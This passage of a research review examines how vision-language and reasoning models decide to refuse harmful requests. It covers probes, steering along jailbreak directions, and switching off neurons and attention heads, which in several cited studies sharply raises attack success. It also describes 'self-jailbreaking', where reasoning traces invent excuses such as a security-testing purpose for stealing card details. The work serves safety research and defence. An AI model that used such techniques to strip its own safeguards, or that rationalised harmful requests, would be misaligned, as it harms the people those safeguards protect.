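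One study compared hidden states for three groups of inputs: harmless ones, harmful ones the model refused and harmful ones it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main direction of variation separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the second separated refused harmful inputs from answered ones. Probes on the middle and later layers could sort the three groups almost perfectly. However, the harmless inputs came from an ordinary training set and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks, so the probes may have relied partly on differences in style.

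The researchers also found safety warnings in many of the harmful answers, and took these as a sign that the model recognised the harm. But some of the phrases they counted, such as "please note that" and "always ensure that", are also common in harmless advice. Even a real warning near the end of an answer doesn't show that the model recognised the harm before it started to answer.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. They defined a jailbreak direction d of length 1, pointing from the average refused harmful input to the average answered one, and measured how far the image moved the state along it:

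s = (h_image − h_text)·d

Suppose an image shifts the state by (3, 4) and d is (1, 0). Then s is 3, which is 0.6 of the shift's length of 5. Whenever this proportion exceeded 0.2, the method subtracted s·d, which would leave a shift of (0, 4) in this example. The researchers also did the reverse, pushing refused requests along d. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a random direction as a control.

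| Measure | No intervention | Jailbreak direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on HADES after removal | 84.9% | 12.4% | 84.2% |
| Attack success on MM-SafetyBench after removal | 81.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| Refused requests answered harmfully after addition | 0% | 67.7% to 80.1% | 0.9% to 1.6% |

Adding the direction causes harmful answers and removing it prevents most of them, so the direction affects whether the model refuses. It is essentially a reversed refusal direction computed from image inputs. Both groups of requests were harmful, so much of the model's representation of harm should cancel out in the subtraction, which makes the direction more specific to the decision to refuse. The cancellation may be incomplete if the model also represented the refused requests as more harmful than the others.

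Wei and colleagues ran the two earlier corrections, CMRM and ShiftDC, on the same inputs. On HADES, attack success against LLaVA-1.5-7B fell only from 84.9% to 74.5% with CMRM and 72.9% with ShiftDC. Both did better on MM-SafetyBench, where attack success was 48.7% with CMRM and 45.7% with ShiftDC. CMRM also cut the model's MM-Vet score from 32.1 to 15.3, although Liu and colleagues had found little loss on other tests. Undoing the whole effect of an image evidently removes useful information too.

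The problem was much smaller in newer models. Without any defence, the attack success rate on the same HADES inputs was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL. The largest model tested had 19 billion parameters.

### Why the accounts disagree

The two studies conflict most clearly on probes, which could barely separate safe from unsafe image inputs in the ShiftDC experiments but did so almost perfectly in Wei and colleagues' study. Much of the difference probably comes from where the harmful content appeared. In the ShiftDC experiments the model had to find it in the picture, whereas Wei and colleagues stated it in the typed request.

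Wei and colleagues object that studies that put the harm in a picture also change the typed words, so the rewording might cause the harmful answers. This objection applies to comparisons with the original explicit request, but less to the ShiftDC probes, because the picture and caption versions used the same question. Their other objection is harder to answer. Fraud or a privacy violation is difficult to depict, so a picture may not contain enough information for anyone to recognise the harm.

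In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the shift depends on what the image shows. They compared the average shifts from harmless images and from jailbreak images at three layers in each of five models, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in all 15 cases. Most of the shift therefore comes from the presence of an image, although jailbreak images pushed the states further in the case the researchers examined most closely.

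Yin and colleagues then subtracted the harmless-image shift while LLaVA-1.5-7B processed jailbreak images. Doing this at layer 16 raised the model's refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%. The real shift clearly outperformed the random one in 13 of the 15 cases. The harmless-image shift also had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 with a direction computed from refused and answered typed requests. They interpret this overlap as movement from refusing towards answering.

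Their main measure was based only on how each answer began. When a language model judged the full answers, it classified 81% to 95% as refusals even before any correction, compared with 11% to 32% under the first measure. The average gain from the correction fell from 41 percentage points to 8. Much of the effect may therefore be on how a refusal begins rather than on whether the model refuses. The researchers also used only requests the models had refused as text, so their experiment couldn't detect whether an image makes a model stricter.

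That possibility matters because the common effect of images doesn't always point away from refusal. The re-centring step in MARS removes a similar component, which in Gemma 3 pointed partly towards refusal. The blank image that Zhang and colleagues used also made some models stricter, so images don't always make requests look safer.

### Four internal tests with a blank image

Zhang and colleagues examined the internals of five models to find where the blank image has its effect. Their first test required no intervention and used settings where the image comes after the request. In this order, the image cannot change the hidden states of the request's tokens, but the refusal threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings.

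An image that follows the request cannot change the model's state at the request's last token, which is where the harmfulness direction appears in text models. The image must act later, through its own tokens, the template tokens before the reply, or the reply itself. The model could still reassess the harm at those later positions.

In the second test, the researchers prevented all tokens after the image from attending to it. The image stayed in the input, so the input's length didn't change. The table shows refusal rates, with MiMo-VL's reasoning switched off.

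| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking attention moved the refusal rate back towards the text-only rate in every row, and past it in MiMo-VL. The change in Kimi-VL was too uncertain to rely on, because the researchers used only 100 requests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking had an effect anywhere in the first 27 layers but none in the last nine, so by then the later tokens already contain the information that affects refusal.

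The LLaVA results are harder to interpret because the image comes before the request in those models, so blocking attention also changes how the model processes the request. In MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal rate for harmless requests ended about 10 points above its text-only level. Zhang and colleagues think the shifted positions of the later tokens or the blocking itself could be responsible, but they had no control to distinguish the two.

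The third test used the refusal direction from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. For each model, the researchers measured the hidden state along this direction at the last input token and used text-only requests to work out how this measurement relates to refusal. They then predicted how much the blank image should change refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Observed change (points) | Predicted change (points) |
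|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In the first three models, the signal measured before the reply began moved the same way as the refusal rate. For MiMo-VL, the predicted fall must be too large, because it exceeds the model's text-only refusal rate of 43.6%. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, the signal hardly moved although refusals rose by 15 to 19 points. Those models may use another direction, or the image may take effect only once they start to reply.

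The fourth test changed the hidden state directly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers calculated the average change that the image makes to the hidden state at the last input token, halfway through the layers. They added this change to the hidden state for 100 harmless text-only requests. Separately, they removed it when the same requests came with an image.

| Condition | Requests refused |
|---|---|
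| Text only | 44 |
| Text only, image's shift added | 65 |
| Text only, random direction added | 39 |
| Blank image | 81 |
| Blank image, image's shift removed | 64 |
| Blank image, random direction removed | 79 |

Adding the shift raised refusals by 21, and removing it lowered them by 17. Each change was about half of the image's full effect of 37 refusals, so a single token position accounts for much of the effect. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model and used only harmless requests, because the model refused 97 of 100 harmful ones with or without the image.

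According to the researchers, the image takes effect when the model makes its final decision to refuse or answer. They make no claim about whether the model's judgement of harm also changes.

### Recognition or decision

The results follow a pattern according to where the harm was:

| Result | Where the harm was | Stage it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Adding caption states made models safer (Xu and colleagues) | Picture | Recognition |
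| Probes struggled to tell safe from unsafe image inputs (ShiftDC study) | Picture | Recognition |
| Text and image inputs formed separate groups (Liu and colleagues) | Typed text | Either |
| Removing the jailbreak direction restored refusals (Wei and colleagues) | Typed text | Decision |
| Removing the average image shift changed how answers began (Yin and colleagues) | Typed text, picture or both | Decision or wording |
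| A blank image after the request changed refusals (Zhang and colleagues) | Typed text, if any | Decision |

The two kinds of failure can occur in the same model, and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed signs of both. Given a harmful picture and a vague question, it may recognise the harm poorly, and the image may also make it less willing to refuse. This is close to the middle candidate from the background section, a shared decision stage with weaker recognition of harm in pictures, except that even a harmless image can shift the shared decision.

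The evidence is stronger for the decision stage than for recognition, because both Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues added and removed the relevant shift and compared it with random directions. The evidence on recognition comes from probes and from experiments that supplied the harmful content in words, all on models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models may recognise harmful pictures better.

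## Switching off neurons and attention heads

To find which parts of a model produce a refusal, researchers switch off neurons or attention heads and check whether the model refuses less. Comparing hidden states can't identify these parts; it shows only how an image changes the model's internal state. Two studies from 2026 ran switching-off experiments and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues found dozens of neurons behind refusals of text in each model, but almost none behind refusals of images. Yu and colleagues found a set of neurons that works across text, images and speech.

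### Testing neurons one at a time

Both studies look mainly at the MLPs. For each token, a unit in an MLP computes

a = σ(g)·u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the hidden state, and the fixed function σ turns g into a gate that lets more or less of u through. The MLP then adds a·w to the hidden state, where w is a vector that belongs to that unit. Li and colleagues treat the gate and u as two separate neurons. They also count each number in the vector that attention adds to the hidden state. This gives about a million candidates per model.

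To narrow these down, the researchers gave each model harmful and harmless typed requests. They kept the harmful requests the model refused and the harmless ones it answered, and trained probes to tell the two groups apart. Between 1,800 and 2,300 neurons per model differed strongly between the groups, and they tested the top 500.

Although the examples were sorted by behaviour, every refused example was also harmful and every answered one harmless, so a probe that only detects topics such as weapons would still do well. The evidence therefore depends on the next step, which tests causation.

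In that step, they replaced one neuron's value on a harmful request with its average value on harmless requests. They measured how much this lowered the probability that the reply would start with a typical refusal token, averaged over 250 harmful requests. They did the same to 300 control neurons and calculated

Z = (D − m)/s

where D is the average drop for the candidate, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the controls. Suppose a candidate lowers the probability by 0.03, while the controls lower it by 0.002 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005. Then Z is 5.6, far outside the normal range. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests, so that only about 5% of the accepted neurons should be false findings.

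Finally, they switched off the accepted neurons and searched twice more for backup neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. A single round would have missed 22% to 62% of the final set, depending on the model.

### Many text neurons, few image neurons

The search found 48 to 130 text neurons per model, with an average of 88. Switching off all of these neurons in a model lowered its refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests of the same kind, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from another dataset. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it.

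Some of these neurons affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When the researchers switched them off in Qwen3.5-9B, stock refusal phrases became much rarer on one set of requests, but refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell only 9% as much, so the model mostly still declined. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, judged refusals fell 1.88 times as much as stock phrases. The researchers searched for neurons that influence the first token of the reply, so they were likely to pick up some that only affect phrasing.

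For images, Li and colleagues paired 2,417 harmful pictures and an equal number of safe ones with the same neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. They also searched one more type of neuron, the numbers in the MLP's output. They found only 0 to 9 neurons per model, for a total of 40 across the ten models.

These few neurons had large effects on held-out pictures from the same collection. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off a single neuron lowered the refusal rate by 40 points. The effects were small and inconsistent on a different collection. Li and colleagues suggest that the neurons respond to visual features that recur in the first collection, where 82.5% of the harmful pictures came from one dataset.

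They then switched off each set on the same test inputs. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points. The figures for harmful requests are averages over eight conditions, seven with different kinds of image and one with no image.

| Model | Harmful request, text neurons off | Neutral instruction and harmful picture, text neurons off | Neutral instruction and harmful picture, image neurons off |
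|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −72.0 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −87.0 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −11.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −27.0 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.0 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | −40.0 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −43.1 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | −48.9 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −26.7 | −26.4 | none found |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | −65.0 | +0.2 | none found |

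In nine of the ten models, switching off neurons identified using only text made the model refuse fewer harmful pictures. The exception, GLM-4.1V, refused only about a tenth of them to begin with. Refusing harmful pictures therefore depends partly on neurons that are also used for text. On average, switching off these neurons eliminated about 30% of refusals for pictures and 47% for harmful requests.

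The Gemma result also shows a weakness in the search, which tests neurons one at a time. The search with images found no neurons in this model, yet switching off its 123 text neurons together lowered refusals of harmful pictures by 26.4 points. A group of neurons can have a large effect even when each has little effect alone. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a sum, and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 5. Switching off one leaves 9, so the model still refuses, but switching off all ten leaves 0, so it no longer does. Finding few image neurons this way is therefore weak evidence that few neurons contribute to refusing images.

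Li and colleagues compared single neurons with controls, but they report no comparison between switching off a whole set and switching off the same number of random neurons. MMLU scores stayed stable, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the falls in refusal.

### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also used generalized eigenvalue decomposition to find directions in the hidden states and rank them by how well they separate harmful from safe inputs. They then ablated increasing numbers of the top directions at one layer.

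They conclude that safety on text concentrates in about five directions, while safety on images needs at least 50. The table shows how many percentage points the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies with stock refusal phrases changed by.

| Directions ablated | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
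| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |

After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, removing one direction lowers refusals of images by 25 points, and removing 50 lowers them by 28. Most of the specific effect on images therefore comes from a single direction, and much of the apparent growth in the effect with more directions comes from removing more of the hidden state.

Refusals have fallen by only 5 points when the effect levels off after five directions, so the method has found very little of the text mechanism. Arditi and colleagues eliminated most refusals in text models by ablating one direction, but they ablated it at every layer.

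In the three other models with usable results for images, going from five directions to 50 lowered refusals by a further 9, 15 and 35 points. Li and colleagues did not test random directions in these models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random directions lowered refusals by a further 14 points, and only the 35-point fall, in Qwen3-VL-2B, is clearly larger than that.

### Neurons active for text, images and speech

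Yu and colleagues selected neurons by how active they are, without first testing what each one causes. They treat a whole MLP unit as one neuron and score it by

S = |mean(a)| × ‖w‖

where the mean is over a set of inputs and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the unit adds to the hidden state. A unit with an average value of 0.5 and a vector of length 4 scores 2. The score measures how much the unit typically contributes to the hidden state, whatever the contribution does.

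They took the 3% of units in each layer that scored highest on 472 harmful requests, separately for text, images and speech. They then dropped every unit that was also in the top 3% on 1,000 harmless inputs, to exclude units needed for general tasks. The units left in all three sets form the shared set.

This subtraction depends on a cutoff, not on how much a unit's activity changes. With a cutoff of 10, a unit that scores 10.1 on harmful requests and 9.9 on harmless ones counts as a safety neuron, while one that scores 50 and 20 does not, even though it responds far more strongly to harmful requests.

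A larger problem is that the researchers added a written instruction to the harmful requests only, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They explain that jailbreak requests may not trigger the model's safety behaviour without the instruction, and that adding it to harmless requests would spoil the comparison. But the same written instruction accompanied the harmful requests in text, images and speech, so units that respond to it could end up in all three sets and make the overlap look larger than it is.

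The masking tests, in which the researchers suppressed the selected units, are better evidence. The table shows attack success rates with no units masked, random units masked, and the selected units masked.

| Units masked | Test inputs | Qwen2.5-Omni | VITA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text set | Text | 1.8%, 1.6%, 28.8% | 10.0%, 9.8%, 58.4% |
| Image set | Text and image | 29.7%, 33.6%, 59.1% | 33.7%, 32.8%, 51.4% |
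| Speech set | Text and speech | 23.2%, 24.4%, 49.0% | 22.0%, 23.0%, 52.6% |
| Shared set | Text and image | 29.7%, 30.7%, 52.1% | 33.7%, 34.5%, 50.5% |
| Shared set | Average over all input types | 29.1%, 30.4%, 45.2% | 27.7%, 28.3%, 46.5% |

On inputs with images, masking the shared set had about three quarters of the effect of masking the whole image set in Qwen2.5-Omni, and nearly the full effect in VITA. Most of the units that matter for images in these tests are therefore also highly active on harmful text and speech. Masking hardly changed scores on OmniBench, a general test with text, images and sound.

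The last row is of limited use because an average can rise even if the result for one type of input doesn't change. The random units are also a weak comparison. Yu and colleagues matched them to the selected units by layer but not by score, and suppressing units that contribute little should have little effect. The stable OmniBench scores are better evidence that the selected units are related to safety.

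### Strengthening the shared neurons

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the models safer by strengthening the shared units. One method triples the units' values while the model runs and needs no training. The other trains only these units' weights, which are less than 0.05% of the backbone's parameters.

| Model and input | Attack success before | Values tripled | Units trained |
|---|---|---|---|
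| Qwen2.5-Omni, text and image | 51.2% | 12.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, text and speech | 23.2% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| VITA-1.5, text and image | 46.0% | 17.0% | 3.6% |
| VITA-1.5, text and speech | 22.0% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, text and image | 59.4% | 29.4% | 7.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, text and speech | 60.2% | 8.2% | 1.4% |

Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose by at most 3 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA. Tripling the units' values is more useful than training for judging whether the mechanism is shared, because the model learns nothing new. The same change to the same units made all three models safer with both images and speech. The training data included text, images and speech, so training could succeed on all of them without a shared mechanism.

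The video results show whether the effect transfers to a new kind of input, because no video was used to find or train the units. On text combined with video, tripling the units' values lowered attack success in Qwen2.5-Omni from 33.4% to 16.0%, and training the units lowered it to 6.2%. These requests came from the same benchmark as the training data, but on a separate video benchmark the rate still fell from 30.6% to 13.9% with tripling and 16.6% with training.

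Training the shared units lowered average attack success in Qwen2.5-Omni from 29.1% to 4.6%, while training an equal number of random units lowered it to 21.0%. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, applied the same scoring formula to Qwen3-VL-8B in ten languages. On requests where the harm was mainly in the image, training the selected units lowered attack success from 30.71% to 6.19%, and training random units worked nearly as well, lowering it to 7.66%. Training can evidently give new safety behaviour to units that had no special role before, so a successful repair is weak evidence about how the original model refuses.

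Shi and colleagues also masked the units without training. Attack success rose to 51.23% on requests with mainly visual harm, and from 19.57% to 58.44% on those with mainly textual harm. With random units masked, the rates were 26.11% and 20.74%. Within each language, the units selected for the two kinds of request overlapped by about 70% to 80%. Overlap between languages was lower, at about 55% to 60% for French, Spanish and German and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. But both kinds of request consisted of a picture with typed text, so this isn't a comparison of pictures with text alone.

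### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues found three image neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B. Switching them off lowered the refusal rate by 7.4 points on held-out pictures from the same collection, but by only 0.4 points on a different collection. In the same model, Shi and colleagues found units whose removal raised attack success on visual harm by about 20 points. Since both studies used the same model, the difference must come largely from the methods and test inputs.

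| | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a neuron | Half of an MLP unit, or one number in the output of attention or an MLP | A whole MLP unit |
| How they select neurons | Each neuron must lower the probability of a refusal | Each neuron must be highly active on harmful inputs only |
| Control during selection | 300 control neurons and a correction for many tests | Subtraction of units active on harmless inputs |
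| Typed text with harmful images | The same neutral instruction for every picture | Part of a jailbreak request, plus an instruction to refuse |
| Number removed at once | One during the search, then the whole set | The whole set |

Li and colleagues' method applies a stricter causal test but can miss neurons that work only in large groups. Yu and colleagues' method can find such groups but also includes units unrelated to refusal. The typed text probably matters too, because with a neutral instruction the model has to recognise the harm in the picture, whereas an instruction to refuse can activate the decision stage directly, whatever the picture shows.

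The results would be consistent with each other if models have a shared decision stage and recognise harm in pictures through many neurons that each contribute a little. Yu and colleagues would then have found mainly the decision stage, which their instruction activates for every type of input. Li and colleagues would have found it with text, but their search with images would have failed because no single neuron contributes enough.

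If this explanation is right, removing Li and colleagues' text neurons should reduce refusals of pictures, and it did in nine models. The shared units should also lie in layers where the model has already processed much of the input. Yu and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the units Shi and colleagues selected were most common in layers 20 to 30.

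After Li and colleagues removed the text neurons, about 70% of the refusals of pictures remained, as did more than half of the refusals of openly harmful requests. The removal evidently left much of the text mechanism intact, so the remaining refusals of pictures may depend on what was left of it. The model may also have a separate mechanism for refusing pictures.

### The experiment that would decide it

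The two-way test from the background section could settle the question if it used large sets of neurons. Li and colleagues ran the test in both directions, from text neurons to pictures and from image neurons to text. Switching off the image neurons changed refusals of harmful requests by less than 2 points in seven of the eight models that had such neurons. But each set contained at most nine neurons, so the result is weak evidence about whether text refusals depend on what the model uses for images.

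Yu and colleagues had larger sets, but they report masking each one only on the type of input used to find it. Their shared set cannot settle the question either, because taking the overlap discards the units found only with images, which are the ones to test. If masking those units makes a model answer harmful pictures but still refuse harmful text, the model has something specific to images. If steering the masked model with a text refusal direction then fails to make it refuse, the masking probably damaged the decision to refuse. If steering still works, the masking more likely damaged the model's recognition of harm.

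Qwen3-VL-8B would suit the test because researchers have already applied both methods to it. The pictures would need a neutral instruction, with no added command to refuse. The random units would have to match the selected ones in both layer and activity. Repeating the search after each removal, as Li and colleagues did, would reduce the risk that backup neurons hide an effect.

### Attention heads

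Attention heads bring information from the picture and the words to the position where the model starts its reply, so probing them can show how widely information about harm is spread across the model. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking!*, trained a separate probe on the output of every head in three vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. The harmful and harmless inputs differed only in the picture. After training on 10% of the data, the probes for more than half of the heads could separate the two groups with over 80% accuracy.

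This fits the idea that recognition is widely spread, but the probes may have relied on how the pictures looked, since a classifier that used only the image encoder reached 94% on the same test. On a second dataset, with harmful content in both pictures and words, the image-encoder classifier did no better than chance, while a classifier using the best heads in the backbone reached 98%. The backbone therefore has information about the request that the image encoder lacks.

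To find the most informative heads, Zheng and colleagues reduced the training data to two examples and repeated the experiment 20 times. A small group of heads stayed above 80% accuracy. They report that switching off 32 of these "safety heads" lowered the refusal rate by 15% and hardly affected general ability, while switching off 32 random heads made the model produce irrelevant replies. Elsewhere they report that refusals increased as they removed more safety heads, which contradicts the main claim.

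The direction of the effect is clearer in a separate test on pictures with adversarial noise. Attack success was 65.1% with all heads active, 69.9% with 32 safety heads off and 93.4% with 64 off. The model still worked with 64 heads off, as its score on MM-Vet, the test of general skill with images, fell only from 30.8 to 29.3. Switching off 32 heads had a small effect, and the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

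When a request included a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B also had fewer safety heads and refused less often than when the request was text alone. After safety training with images, its refusal rate rose from 41.92% to 81.28% and the number of safety heads increased. Both results are consistent with the model recognising harm less well in pictures, but the heads were counted with probes, which doesn't show that having fewer of them caused the lower refusal rate. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes heads in reasoning models that work against refusal, so removing them makes harmful answers rarer.

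In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, which introduced the SASA defence, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) switched off each attention head in turn and measured how far this rotated the main direction of the last layer's hidden states on 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused. They ranked the heads by this rotation, excluding those that also ranked highly on harmless inputs. Switching off the top five raised attack success on previously refused inputs by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B.

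Most of these heads were in early layers. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs formed separate groups only around layer 15, so the researchers concluded that the model checks for safety before it fully understands the input. That would differ from the late, shared decision stage that the neuron studies suggest. But an early head affects every later layer, so switching it off may distort the input to a decision that the model makes much later. The test also used only requests that the model had refused, so any disturbance could only lower the refusal rate. The researchers report no comparison with random heads.

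## Models before and after reasoning training

Reasoning training changes the weights of an existing model, the parent, so researchers can compare the parent with the resulting reasoning model. If refusals become rarer, the training may have damaged the parent's refusal mechanism or left it intact but inactive. Most of these comparisons measure only behaviour. In a few, researchers also take a direction from the parent and test it in the reasoning model, which shows more directly whether the parent's mechanism still works.

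### More harmful answers after reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three reasoning models with the Qwen chat model they describe as the parent of all three. All four have 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers that a separate moderation model classified as harmful. GPQA is a test of PhD-level science questions.

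| Model | Harmful score | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen parent | 16.70 | 40.40% |
| LIMO | 29.50 | 49.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 50.70 | 55.56% |
| s1.1 | 60.40 | 58.59% |

The better a model reasoned, the more harmful answers it gave, but three models are too few to establish a rule. LIMO and s1.1 were each trained on only about 1,000 worked examples, yet one model's harmful score rose by 13 points and the other's by 44. The amount of data therefore can't explain the difference, so the content of the examples or the training settings must matter. Some of the test questions are also mild, such as one that asks for the "f word" in Spanish.

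The DeepSeek comparison is less certain than the other two. Li, Si and colleagues report in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) that DeepSeek did not build its distilled models from safety-trained ones. If so, the distilled model and the Qwen chat model both come from the same base model, and the distilled model may refuse less partly because it never had the chat model's safety training.

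Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned s1.1 on 1,000 safety examples. Examples with short, direct refusals lowered its harmful score to 0.80, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.40% to 32.49%, below the parent model's 40.76%. Examples with long reasoning before the refusal reduced accuracy less, to 56.31%, but lowered the harmful score only to 30.80.

Other safety behaviours don't all change the way refusal does. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of reasoning models with matched chat models. In models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, the average toxicity score rose from 17.72% to 41.93%, while the share of discriminatory answers to neutral prompts stayed at about 5%. These models also refused 82.73% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.52% for the chat models. A lower tendency to refuse can't explain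 both the extra toxicity and the extra refusals.

### Traces that excuse a harmful request

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe one way reasoning leads to harmful answers. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details, a model may help after writing in its trace that the user could be a security professional testing a shop's defences, even though the user never said so. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in models trained only on harmless material such as mathematics and code.

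On 313 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against the parent models and between 60% and 95% of the time against the reasoning models. Even vague guidance counted as a success, so this is a strict measure of safety. A self-jailbreaking sentence appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so many of those successes need another explanation.

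In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also contained a correct statement that the request was harmful. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe. But all these prompts were harmful, so a model that labelled every prompt unsafe would have scored 100%.

To see what changed internally, Yong and Bach studied s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 science and mathematics examples. They computed two directions in the original Qwen model. They found the compliance direction by using system prompts that told the model either to help with every request or to refuse, and the perceived-harm direction by telling it to classify requests as either harmful or harmless. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

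At the last token of harmful prompts, the parent model's hidden states pointed strongly away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it. Part of the change is therefore present before s1.1-7B writes any reasoning.

The trace then adds to it. The researchers regenerated each self-jailbreaking sentence, keeping the earlier text the same, until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking. The table shows how each kind of sentence changed the projections on the two directions, averaged over 102 cases.

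| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse clearly changes the hidden states, but a sentence about a harmless purpose might do that without affecting the answer. The steering results are better evidence that the change affects the answer. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. The researchers then added the perceived-harm direction just after the excuse, and refusals became more common as they increased its strength. Subtracting the compliance direction also increased refusals.

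It is less clear whether reasoning training weakened the model's initial recognition of harm. When the researchers computed the perceived-harm direction from response tokens, the harmful prompts scored as safe, but when they used prompt tokens, the same prompts scored as very harmful in both the parent model and s1.1-7B. Perceived harm fell after self-jailbreaking sentences with either method.

### What the training data left out

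Yong and Bach then retrained the model from the same parent, adding 50 safety examples to the original 1,000. The added examples came from STAR-1, a dataset of reasoning traces in which a model recalls a written safety policy and applies it to the request. Attack success fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on the reasoning tests. The same method reduced attack success for a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%. On WildJailbreak, a harder set of jailbreak prompts, attack success for the Qwen model fell from 90.7% to 19.7%.

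Both versions learned from the same reasoning examples, so a model can learn to reason without losing its refusals. The original data did nothing to preserve them. After the repair, excuses still appeared in about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers. But the repair lowered the model's projection on the compliance direction, so the 50 examples probably affected the decision to refuse more than the habit of making excuses.

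STAR-1's method resembles deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal develops gradually over GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning trace, whereas in the distilled model R1-Distill-Llama-8B it can depend on the first sentence. They warn that findings from distilled models may not apply to models trained in other ways. But the two models also differ in size, architecture and general training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. Isolating it would require training GPT-OSS-20B again without the safety examples and rewards.

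*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a safety objective made Qwen3-8B refuse more requests in high-risk categories than fine-tuning on STAR-1 did. It also reports GPQA accuracy of 49.24% before safety training, 49.68% after reinforcement learning and 47.54% after fine-tuning on STAR-1.

Researchers disagree about reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that it maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts. They also offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, ideal training changes the probability of each reasoning path r in proportion to

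p_new(r) ∝ p_old(r) × e^(g(r)/β)

where g(r) is the chance that the path leads to a correct answer, and β sets how strongly training penalises changes from the old model. Suppose there are two equally likely paths, one that always succeeds and one that never does. With β = 1, their new probabilities are about 73% and 27%. If both paths are safe 90% of the time, overall safety stays at 90%. If the successful path is safe 80% of the time and the other always, safety falls from 90% to about 85%. Safety therefore stays the same if it is unrelated to success.

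This argument treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its response to a harmful request that was not in the training data. Yong and Bach found that attacks succeeded at high rates on two models they list as trained only by reinforcement learning. One of them, Nemotron, started from a distilled DeepSeek model and may have inherited the vulnerability.

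### Reasoning models that take images

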